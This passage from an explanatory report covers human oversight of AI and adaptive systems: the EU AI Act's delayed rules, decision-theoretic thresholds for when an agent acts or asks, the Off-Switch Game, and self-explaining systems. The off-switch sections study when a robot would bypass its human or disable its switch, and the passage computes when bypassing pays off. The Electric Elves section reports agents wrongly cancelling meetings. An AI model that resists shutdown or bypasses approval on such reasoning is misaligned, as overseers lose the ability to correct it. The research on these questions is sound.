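None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the law. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk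 systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but changed where it applies. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may limit specific requirements, including oversight, if product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery moves out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, so the warehouse robot would fall under machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by August 2028. The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude software used only to optimise performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply to an adaptive traffic light that only shortens delays while a separate control box prevents conflicting green lights.

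### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In 2022 the technology policy researcher Ben Green published a more basic objection, after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. Many restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. Green argued that such rules depend on abilities people often lack. If overseers cannot reliably spot a system's errors, requiring them to watch it does not fix those errors, but it can make a flawed system look acceptable because the organisation using it can point to the person overseeing it.

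The evidence that Sterz and colleagues review partly supports this objection. People follow wrong outputs and overrule correct ones, and training and confidence scores help inconsistently. It is also ironic to ask people to supervise a system that an organisation bought because it was supposed to decide better than they do. Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions, which should have evidence that people can perform the oversight before relying on it.

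People do sometimes catch errors. A 2020 study of a child-welfare hotline, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that call workers were less likely to follow the system's risk scores when those scores were wrong. Sterz and colleagues also point to designs that give people a more limited task. In one, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead with it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This makes the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks, but nobody checks the machine's single answers, even when they are wrong.

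Supporters of the AI Act can add that it requires risk management, accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems, as well as human oversight. This answers, at least on paper, the charge that an overseer is a substitute for a sound system. It does not fully meet Green's demand for evidence, because Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight but does not explicitly require a trial in which overseers must find real errors.

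Sterz and colleagues mainly reply that critics and supporters both need a clear idea of effective oversight before they can judge it. They are right that a failed stop-button arrangement does not discredit a well-designed one. But their conditions only identify what to test, so Green's demand for evidence from testing still stands. Adaptive systems make this demand harder to meet, because a trial showing that overseers catch a system's errors in March may be weak evidence that they will catch the errors it makes in September.

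## When should the system act, ask or hand over?

A system that can reach its user can go ahead, ask first, or do nothing. Asking every time would mean 600 approval requests an hour in the traffic example, while never asking would leave the user to find mistakes afterwards. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing, based on the probability and value of each outcome. The calculation is easy, but the result depends heavily on how carefully people answer.

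### Weighing the options

In the late 1990s Microsoft Research built LookOut, a program that read the user's email and offered to make calendar appointments from it. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) uses LookOut to show how software can share the initiative with its user, so that either can start an action. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

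Horvitz assigns a value, or utility, to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. If the user wants the action with probability p, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, and the system picks the option with the highest result.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a folder and could delete some old drafts. A deletion that the user wants is worth 1, and an unwanted one is worth −3 because the user has to recover the files. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 0.1 for the interruption. If the user always answers correctly, asking leads to a deletion only when the user wants one:

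act: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

ask: p − 0.1

do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking when 4p − 3 is greater than p − 0.1, which means p must be above 2.9/3, or about 0.967. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.1 and about 0.967. If it could not ask, it should act whenever p was above 0.75, and at that threshold one in four of its deletions would be a mistake.

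The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If there is no backup and an unwanted deletion counts as a loss of 30 instead of 3, the agent should ask until p reaches about 0.997. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

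LookOut let users control how much it did without permission, either by entering their own utilities or by setting the two thresholds directly. It was also designed to limit the damage from bad guesses. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

The rule can lead the agent to the wrong choice if its estimate of p is inaccurate. If the agent estimates p at 0.97 when the true probability is 0.8, it deletes the drafts and gains 0.2 on average, when asking would have gained 0.7. Horvitz reports no measurements of whether the rule served LookOut's users better than a simpler one would have.

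### When the user approves too much

So far the user has answered perfectly. Now suppose that the user still approves every wanted deletion but also approves an unwanted one with probability 0.864. The figure comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The expected utility of asking becomes:

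ask: p − 3 × 0.864 × (1 − p) − 0.1 = 3.592p − 2.692

The value of asking, 3.592p − 2.692, is above zero only when p is greater than 2.692/3.592, or about 0.749. Acting has a value of 4p − 3, which is better than asking when p is greater than 0.308/0.408, or about 0.755. The agent should now ask only if p is between 0.749 and 0.755. If the user approved 87% of unwanted deletions, asking would never be the best option.

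The value of asking depends on the quality of the answer. Asking improves on acting only by stopping unwanted actions. At p = 0.8, the careless user's refusals prevent an average loss of 3 × 0.2 × 0.136, or about 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for interrupting. Asking can also be worse than doing nothing, because the user may approve a bad action. A designer who wrongly assumes a perfect user would have the agent ask at p = 0.5 and expect it to gain 0.4 each time, but with the careless user it would lose about 0.9.

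Real users also refuse some actions that they should approve. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper that comes up again below, inspired a general treatment of such errors by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They show that the expected value of leaving a decision to a fallible person depends on five numbers:

value of deferring = p × r × G − (1 − p) × e × L

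p is the probability that the action is good, G is its average gain if good, and L is its average loss if bad. The person approves good actions with probability r and bad ones with probability e. Subtracting the loss caused by the interruption gives the value of asking in the folder example.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides realistic values for r and e. In this experiment on approval prompts for AI agents, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones with a conventional prompt, and 24.2% and 85.8% with the most informative prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of arranging the same facts around their consequences could not be distinguished from chance. If we count unsafe requests as unwanted and keep the payoffs from the folder example, the range in which the agent should ask changes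 as follows.

| User | Approves wanted actions | Approves unwanted actions | Asking is best when p is between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly attentive | 100% | 0% | 0.10 and 0.97 |
| Sees the most informative prompt | 85.8% | 24.2% | 0.52 and 0.90 |
| Sees a conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 0.68 and 0.87 |
| Misses most unwanted actions | 100% | 86.4% | 0.749 and 0.755 |

The better prompt doubles the width of the range, even though it makes people refuse more of the actions they should allow.

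All these figures treat a user's error rate as fixed, but it probably rises with the number of questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety filter that sends a reviewer five of an agent's actions a day with one that sends 500. The second isn't necessarily safer, because the reviewer has limited attention and every routine question uses some of what a dangerous one will need. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest when the filter passed on only some of the actions. A rule applied to one decision at a time doesn't account for this, because each question may be worth its 0.1 even if all of them together wear the user out.

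### Passing a decision back and forth

If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited a while and then went away. This is fine for a calendar suggestion, but not when other people are waiting for the decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied what a system should do when others are waiting. A system with "adjustable autonomy" varies how much it decides for itself, passing decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back.

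Electric Elves was a set of software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California developed for their own group. Each member had an agent that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. The agent most often had to decide whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but frequent questions were a nuisance, and colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room when the agent asked.

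In the first version, the agents learned from users' past choices which decisions to make themselves and which to pass on. An agent that passed on a decision waited for an answer indefinitely, and so did the colleagues in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit, so that an agent acted by itself after five minutes without an answer. This led to several failures:

- One agent wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
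- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.

The time limit kept meetings from stalling, but when it expired the agent had to decide, often with no more information than when it had asked. The agents also did not consider how serious a mistake would be or plan ahead. Each five-minute delay was reasonable by itself, but one long delay would have annoyed people much less than fifty short ones.

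Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with plans that can move a decision several times. An agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time for a reply, and finally decide by itself. The value of such a plan depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to answer in time, and how much the waiting costs. For a plan in which the agent asks and then takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is:

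EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Qᵤ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely the user is to answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that they have not answered by time T. Qᵤ and Qₐ are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W is the loss from having waited that long. The agent should take the decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own.

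The formula shows why a fixed limit of five minutes worked badly. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, but an hour when the agent contacted them on a handheld device. If they are equally likely to answer at any moment, as the model assumes, they will answer within five minutes 63% of the time at a desk but only 8% of the time on a handheld. The table gives some of the expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated, in arbitrary units.

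| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay the meeting, then act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column result from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the plans means more than the sizes of the losses. For the large meeting, asking an absent user is no better than acting alone. The best plan changes with the user's location, so the agents had to choose one each time. They used a Markov decision process, a standard planning method that accounts for possible future events and their probabilities. This process also effectively ruled out delaying the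 same meeting a fourth time.

In their experiments, as the penalty for changing a meeting rose, the agents' plans included more questions to the user at first and then fewer. The agent needs the user most when the penalty is moderate, because neither changing the meeting nor leaving it alone is clearly right. A mistake matters little when the penalty is low, so the agent can act, and when the penalty is very high, the agent can be confident that it should leave the meeting alone.

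In seven months of use in 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and usually made at least half of the delays on their own. The new version did not repeat the failures of the old one. This is encouraging, but the trial had only about ten users, all from the developers' own group, and no comparison group. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

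A more important gap is that the model assumes any answer is correct, though it includes the chance that a user won't answer. That assumption is reasonable for an attentive colleague who knows their own schedule. But someone approving their hundredth command of the day may say yes carelessly, even if the plan gives them more time to answer.

Scerri and colleagues also let users set constraints that the planner had to obey, whatever the expected utility. Some users barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require the agent to ask before doing anything in the five minutes before a meeting. Users could keep a decision for themselves even if the software calculated that its own choice would be better.

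### Leaving the off switch alone

Without such constraints, a system that maximises expected utility hands over a decision only when that improves the expected result. A sufficiently capable system might apply the same reasoning to its off switch. Many researchers have worried about this because a system can't achieve its objective while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if nobody has programmed it to preserve itself.

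Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe conditions under which a system would instead have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot has an objective of maximising a person's utility but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

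Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's utility for the person, which the robot doesn't know. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with that utility. Switching off has a utility of zero.

In the folder example, suppose p is 0.9 and asking carries no penalty. Acting is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9, because the person blocks the unwanted deletions and allows the others. The incentive to wait is the difference, 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person the incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about what the person wants, and extra information cannot make a rational decision worse if getting it carries no penalty. A shutdown caused by lightning gives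 no such information, so the robot has no incentive to allow it.

The robot's incentive to leave the off switch working shrinks as it becomes more certain. When it is certain (p = 1), acting and waiting are both worth 1, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch working. If the person might also make a mistake, waiting is then worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler wouldn't know when to stop it.

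Adults make mistakes too. If p is again 0.9 and a person allows 86.4% of unwanted deletions, blocking the rest is worth 3 × 0.1 × 0.136, or about 0.04, to the robot. If the person also refuses more than about 4.5% of wanted deletions, the robot does better by bypassing the person. In the experiment on approval prompts, participants refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests when shown the conventional or the most informative prompts.

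For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has a simple form:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the person is more likely to allow better actions, a tendency measured by π′. The second is the loss from letting the person overrule the robot's best guess, which happens with probability Pr(C). If the person's decisions are unrelated to the action's value, only this loss remains.

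Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with too much uncertainty about what people want was less useful, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They recommend that a system's uncertainty match the real uncertainty about what people want, which is hard to achieve. Relying on uncertainty also protects people least when a system is confident and wrong, which is when they would most need the off switch.

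In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. The game describes what a system has reason to do if its designers have already given it the right kind of objective, but it does not show how to build that objective into an agent that runs on a language model.

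*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies a related situation where the system already operates largely on its own. At each step the agent chooses between acting and asking, while the person chooses between trusting and overseeing. The person can correct the agent only when the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent acts, the person cannot override it, because the game represents settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Safety then depends on the agent choosing to ask. An engineer who wants the user to have "ultimate control", as Tomforde and colleagues require, would have to give the user a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent asking.

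### Stepping in while the system runs

Users of continuous automation often need to change something after it has started. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) defines an intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its predefined behaviour while it is running. Interventions are exceptional and take effect immediately. They let designers automate more, because nobody has to foresee every exception.

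An intervention also temporarily returns a person from coarse to finer control of the system. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With parking assistance, the driver only chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre, and with a fully autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a space.

Users' interventions are often ambiguous. Someone in a self-driving car who presses the accelerator and then releases it may want to slow down or to return to the automatic speed. A user who takes a detour may want it only for today, or may have changed jobs. The automation also has to resume afterwards. Schmidt and Herrmann cite truck drivers who switch off automatic distance control, forget to turn it on again, and cause accidents. They recommend giving interventions a limited duration and a clear way to end them.

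Their principles for designers include making automated behaviour predictable, showing users how they can intervene, letting them preview the effects, and making both automated actions and interventions easy to reverse. The system should also show who controls what, while demanding little attention. These aims conflict, because every option or warning displayed takes some attention. Suppose a traffic engineer sets the green times by hand for a football crowd. A good interface would first simulate the resulting queues, then show that manual settings are in force, and return to automatic control when the crowd has gone. The principles are plausible, but they come from Shneiderman's older rules for interface design and from worked examples, not from tests on users.

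AI agents offer some of these options, though many still rely on simple approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems and found that most asked for approval of single commands or calls. The simplest prompts only let users allow or deny the action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets users edit the action before approving it, so they can correct a mostly good plan without rejecting it.

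*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two designs with graded levels of control. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or return control to a person, who changes the details or adds missing information before the action goes ahead. A yes-or-no prompt is of little use when information is missing, because the user can't supply it through the prompt.

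### People inside the adaptation loop

The four steps of Kephart and Chess's adaptation loop include no specific role for a person. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) add people to every step. They developed the extended loop for drones that help emergency crews, for example in searches. The drones can work independently, but people and drones can request help from each other when uncertain.

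In the monitoring step, the system collects data about itself, its surroundings and people, including people's instructions, workload and response times. It could use these data to estimate whether a question is likely to get a good answer. LookOut did this only in part, through its timing, and Electric Elves estimated only how quickly a person would reply.

In the analysis step, people and machines both interpret the situation, but people are slower. By the time an operator has understood a snapshot of a drone's status, that status may have changed. Cleland-Huang and colleagues therefore call for displays that update continuously and show the drone's past decisions, so that the operator can look up why it turned back, for example. Designers must decide separately when to offer such explanations.

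In the planning step, people can change the mission's goals or temporarily take over a task. The system can also plan to change how it interacts with people, such as by sending fewer alerts when their responses slow down. This responds to the attention problem, but a tired operator may then miss an important alert. During execution, people and machines carry out the plan together or divide the tasks between them.

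In *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) developed the design further and deployed several parts of it in a simulator or on real drones. One addition is a model of the operator's mental workload that the drones can use to decide whether to act alone. The work shows that engineers can build such a loop, but it does not show that teams using it make better decisions.

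Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*, give more quantitative evidence for a similar idea with AdaptEASE, a system that predicts how a joint mission between people and robots will turn out. If the prediction is bad, the system looks for a change that balances the robots' performance against the people's comfort. They tested it on 1,000 configurations of a case study with healthcare robots, and a slower formal check confirmed an improvement in 75% of the optimised configurations. The check runs separately to avoid delaying the adaptation, so a robot may already have made a change when the check fails to confirm that it helped.

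People and machines can also make conflicting plans. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, flight-control software called MCAS wrongly registered that the aircraft's nose was too high and pushed it down, while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. The designers had not equipped the software to detect or resolve this struggle. The 2024 version of the extended loop includes a model for handling disagreements between people and drones. A rule that the person always prevails would probably have helped those pilots, but it would be wrong for the toddler in the self-driving car.

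## How does a system explain its own behaviour?

Explaining to an operator why a drone turned back requires a record of what its sensors reported, a model of how its software decides, and a way to put the result into words. Researchers have combined these parts in different ways. For their 2026 review, Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries for papers published since 2000, found 507 and kept 105. They define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behaviour at runtime (while the system is in use). Only 24 of the 105 papers met this definition, largely because the reviewers are strict about what counts as an explanation.

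### What counts as an explanation

Beyer and colleagues require an explanation to link grounds, cause and effects. The grounds are the important facts behind the behaviour, the cause is at least one reason why those facts led to it, and the effects are the steps of the behaviour itself. If a traffic light lengthens the green on the main road from 40 to 55 seconds, a full explanation would be that traffic on the main road rose from 600 to 900 vehicles an hour, that the software predicts the least delay from a longer green at that volume, and that the light therefore added 15 seconds. "Because of heavy traffic" would not be enough.

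Two popular techniques for explaining machine-learning models, LIME and SHAP, fail this test. LIME makes small changes to a model's inputs and measures how the output changes. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Both produce scores that rank the inputs by importance. For the traffic light, the ranking might be main-road traffic first, side-street traffic second and the time of day third. The engineer would learn which inputs mattered but not why they led to a longer green light. The reviewers exclude heatmaps of medical images for the same reason, because a doctor still has to work out how the highlighted pixels relate to the diagnosis.

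Plain logs fail instead because they leave the reader to work out the explanation. A log may contain every vehicle count and signal change, but the software has not selected the relevant entries or connected them.

This standard concerns the form of an explanation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a definition from a research seminar that concerns its effect. Under this definition, something explains a behaviour to a group if a typical member understands the behaviour after taking it in. In the seminar's example, a navigation system directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a report of an accident. The full log of traffic messages would explain the detour to an engineer, but a driver needs a symbol on the map or a short text. Some of the logs that the reviewers exclude would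 therefore qualify as explanations, but finding out which of the 24 approaches qualify would require testing them on the people they are meant for.

The form-based standard is easier to apply, but it admits some odd cases. One of the 24 papers uses a language model to label web addresses as harmless or phishing and to justify each label in at most forty words. A justification can have the form the definition requires without reporting what actually led to the label.

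*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formally defines a system as self-explainable if it is explainable and the explaining system is the same as the explained one. Beyer and colleagues also accept a separate component that sits above the working system, since it becomes part of a larger system. Whether an add-on program makes a traffic light self-explaining therefore depends on whether the engineer counts the program as part of the system. In practice, the program's access to the controller's internal data matters more. If it can read the controller's predicted delays, it can report them, whereas an outside observer would have to guess.

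In the review, an explanation "at runtime" can come during the behaviour, shortly after it, or in a later investigation of a complicated failure.

### A longer green, step by step

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) turns the adaptation loop into a procedure for producing explanations. Cyber-physical systems are computer systems that control physical processes, such as cars and factories. The procedure, MAB-EX, keeps the loop's first two steps, monitor and analyse, but then builds an explanation and explains it to a recipient instead of planning and executing a change. Designers can add it to a system whether or not the system adapts.

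Suppose the engineer notices at ten past five that the main road's green light lasts 55 seconds instead of the usual 40, and that cars are waiting longer on the side street. MAB-EX could handle the engineer's question as follows.

- **Monitor.** The software has been recording the vehicle counts, the signal plans, any changes of goal and any requests from neighbouring intersections. It may also record earlier questions and explanations.
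- **Analyse.** The software looks for something that needs explaining. Here the engineer has asked, so it finds the moment when the green changed. It could also have reacted by itself to an irregularity, such as a sudden jump in the counts or a series of commands that contradict each other.
- **Build.** The software consults an *explanation model*, which links behaviour to possible causes. A simple one is a tree with "main-road green lengthened" at the top. Its branches are "more traffic on the main road", "request from a neighbour" and "new goal", each with a condition that the software can check. Only the first condition holds, because traffic has risen from 600 to 900 vehicles an hour. A more detailed entry below it adds that the predicted average delay is 25 seconds with the long green and 34 with the usual one.
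- **Explain.** The software consults a *recipient model*, which describes what the listener knows and wants. The engineer gets the figures. A driver might get one sentence about heavy traffic on the main road.

*SmartEx* (2024), a design for smart homes and similar environments, divides the last two steps in much the same way. Because the home follows explicit rules, one component can work out which of them produced the behaviour. Another adapts the result to the user and the situation, using details such as the time or the user's age.

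The tree takes little work to build and needs few or no changes to the system it explains. But someone who knows the system has to write it by hand, and it covers only the events that person expected. If a faulty detector counts each lorry twice, the condition "more traffic on the main road" still holds, and the engineer gets a fluent explanation of a decision based on a wrong count. The figure of 900 may make the engineer suspicious, but the tree would reveal the fault only if its author had included a branch for detectors that disagree with those at the next intersection.

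Blumreiter and colleagues also describe a more capable explanation model made of small executable scenarios, each of which specifies what the system must or must not do after certain events. Their example is a system that tells drivers whether they may pass roadworks. A driver has to stop although the road ahead looks free. Two scenarios forbid entry, one because a car is coming the other way and the other because an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. The software combines the designers' notes on these scenarios into a sentence. If the driver asks why an emergency vehicle is registered, the software searches the past states for the event that made this condition true. It could also run the scenarios forward to estimate when the driver may go. A tree of causes can't do that, but the scenarios require a much more detailed description of the system.

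Both kinds of model become outdated if the system learns. MAB-EX therefore includes a component that updates them using machine learning, expert advice or both. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather that its explanation model doesn't cover, it can't explain the manoeuvre at the time, but it may be able to later. This is a limitation for adaptive systems because the explanation model often doesn't yet cover the behaviour that surprises people most.

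### What the longer green is for

The tree shows the engineer what triggered the change. A goal model would show what the change was supposed to achieve and which assumption the designers relied on. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012) argue in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* that a system should explain its behaviour in terms of its requirements, because these are closer to what users care about than software details are.

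In an example from Bencomo and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean at night, when electricity is cheap, or when the flat is empty, so that nobody trips over it. The goal model contains both options and their effects on cost and safety, but it doesn't determine which is better. The designers choose night cleaning based on an explicit assumption, called a claim, that the robot is not a tripping hazard at night. They divide the claim into parts that the robot can check, for example that nobody switches on a light and nothing bumps into the robot. If either check fails, the claim fails too, and the robot switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

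Later the owners find that the robot costs more to run than they expected. The robot can explain that it has to avoid tripping people and could not clean at night because the owners often got up and turned on the lights. The owners now understand the bill but still dislike it, so they ask the developer for a change. In the new version, a robot that has to stop one night tries again the next night before changing its schedule.

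The same method works for the longer green. Suppose the goal is to keep traffic moving through the intersection, and the designers have included a balanced plan and a plan with a long green for the main road. The long green reduces the average delay but may keep drivers on the side street waiting. The designers assume that it does little harm as long as the side street's queue clears on every green, which the detectors can check. The system could then explain that the long green keeps the average delay low and that the side street's queue has cleared in each of the last ten cycles. If the queue did not clear, the light would return to the balanced plan and could give the failed assumption as the reason.

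The engineer can act on this. Someone who knows that the side-street detector misses cyclists can see that the assumption is unsafe, even though every figure in the MAB-EX explanation may be correct. The two methods are compatible because a goal model can serve as the explanation model in MAB-EX.

Bencomo and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of GridStix, a network of battery-powered sensors that had predicted floods on the River Ribble in England. The network was no longer in place, so they based the simulator on several months of its data. The designers had chosen WiFi over Bluetooth for times of high water, even though it used more power, because they assumed that Bluetooth would leave more sensors cut off. When monitoring contradicted this assumption, the simulated network switched to Bluetooth. With 30% cloud cover, it then lasted about 250 hours instead of 180. Someone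 surprised by the longer life could trace it to the switch, and the switch to the failed assumption.

The method explains which of the designers' options the system chose and why. It can't yet explain an option that the system generated itself, because the designers have to define all the options and their effects beforehand. Organic Traffic Control continually generates new signal plans, so a goal model could explain the type of plan that the system chose but not the plan's exact timings.

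### Asking about the past

An engineer may also want to know whether traffic on the side street has been waiting too long all month. The software can answer only if it has kept the right data, and searching ordinary logs is slow. In *History-Aware Explanations* (2022), Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues store a system's history in a temporal graph database. The database records the system's parts and the links between them at each moment, and saves space by storing only what has changed. Its entries connect goals, observations and decisions, and show whether a person or the system made each decision. Users can query patterns over time, such as every period in which reliability stayed below its target.

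The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated network that copies data between servers to protect it from loss. The network can connect the servers by a minimal set of links, which is cheap and fast, or by a set with spare links, which is more reliable. It has targets for cost, reliability and performance. From step 324 of the 1,000-step simulation, the network lost many data packets and its reliability fell below the target. It kept using the minimal set because the priorities people had given it at the start still favoured that option.

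A screen showed the developer the history of all three measures and the option in use. The software described how relevant it would be to raise the priority of reliability, and the developer did so at step 646. Reliability then rose above its target, while cost and performance worsened slightly but stayed within theirs. The explanation thus came with a matching control, which few of the other methods offer. However, the developer was on the team that had built the network, and the researchers assumed an attentive, experienced and relaxed user. The problem also lasted 322 steps before anyone intervened. A history helps only if someone looks at it or the software draws attention to the problem.

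This version mainly explained trends. It could show that reliability fell when packets were lost, but the researchers left the cause of the losses for later work.

### Separating causes from coincidences

A history can mislead when two things happen together but one doesn't cause the other. Suppose the main road's green light tends to last longer when it rains. The rain may bring more cars, and the light may respond only to the cars. A program that looks for patterns in the data could still report rain as the reason. The engineer would then expect a long green on every wet evening, even when the roads are empty.

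A causal model avoids this by specifying which variables influence which others. In the traffic example, one arrow would lead from rain to the number of cars and another from the number of cars to the length of the green light, but no arrow would lead directly from rain to the green light. The model can then predict whether the green light would have lasted as long with the same traffic in dry weather. It needs measurements of the relevant variables and a diagram that a person has drawn correctly or software has learned. Learning the diagram is difficult because most data-driven methods find only correlations.

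Beyer and colleagues describe several attempts to use such models. Kridalukmana and colleagues built a causal network for a self-driving car, in which probabilities describe how strongly each factor affects the next. They tested it in a driving simulator, where it displayed an explanation whenever something needed explaining. Two other proposals are still theoretical. Schwammberger proposed causal diagrams that software could revise while an urban transport system runs, and Al-Falouji and colleagues proposed that an autonomous passenger ferry could detect unusual behaviour, learn its causes and then explain them.

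Ziesche and colleagues took a simpler approach, training a neural network to detect unusual behaviour in a model car and match it with a cause from a fixed list. The network can identify causes on the list, but it cannot correctly identify a cause that is missing from it.

### When many components decide

The model car is a single machine, but in many adaptive systems no single component has all the information needed to explain a decision. A traffic light may stay green longer because a neighbouring light has reported a group of approaching cars, and that light may have released the cars together at the request of a third intersection. Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that most work on explainable AI assumes that one agent makes all the decisions.

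*A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (2022), by Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, describes how a smart home can explain its behaviour when its devices come from different makers and change over time. Each device or group of devices has a local explainer that contains information about how it works. A central component, called Spotlight, combines the local explainers' output into an answer for the user. When the owners add a device, its explainer can be added without rewriting the rest.

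Such a design might explain the earlier case of the cat that set off the music. The loudspeaker's explainer would report that a signal indicated a person in the room, and the new sensor's explainer would report that it had detected movement close to the floor. Neither report is a satisfactory explanation alone, but together they suggest the cat. The local explainers need a common vocabulary for this, which devices from competing makers rarely share.

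In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) works out what a system would have to record to explain its own behaviour. In the paper's opening scenario, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second part of this answer and, after further questions, learns that the image-processing component had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person because packages hid much of the body.

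To allow this kind of questioning, each component would have its own recorder and explainer, and a single interface would pass questions to the right one. Answering "Why did the car do this?" requires a record of the facts and rules behind the action. "Why didn't it do that?" is harder to answer, since the car may have no record of something it didn't do. Either the recorder must store the alternatives that each component considered, or the explainer must be able to rerun the component to see what would have changed its output. Storing everything would take a lot of space. Winikoff also wants the recorders to be tamper-proof, because an explanation that someone can edit after an accident is of little use to an investigator.

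### Controllers with no readable rules

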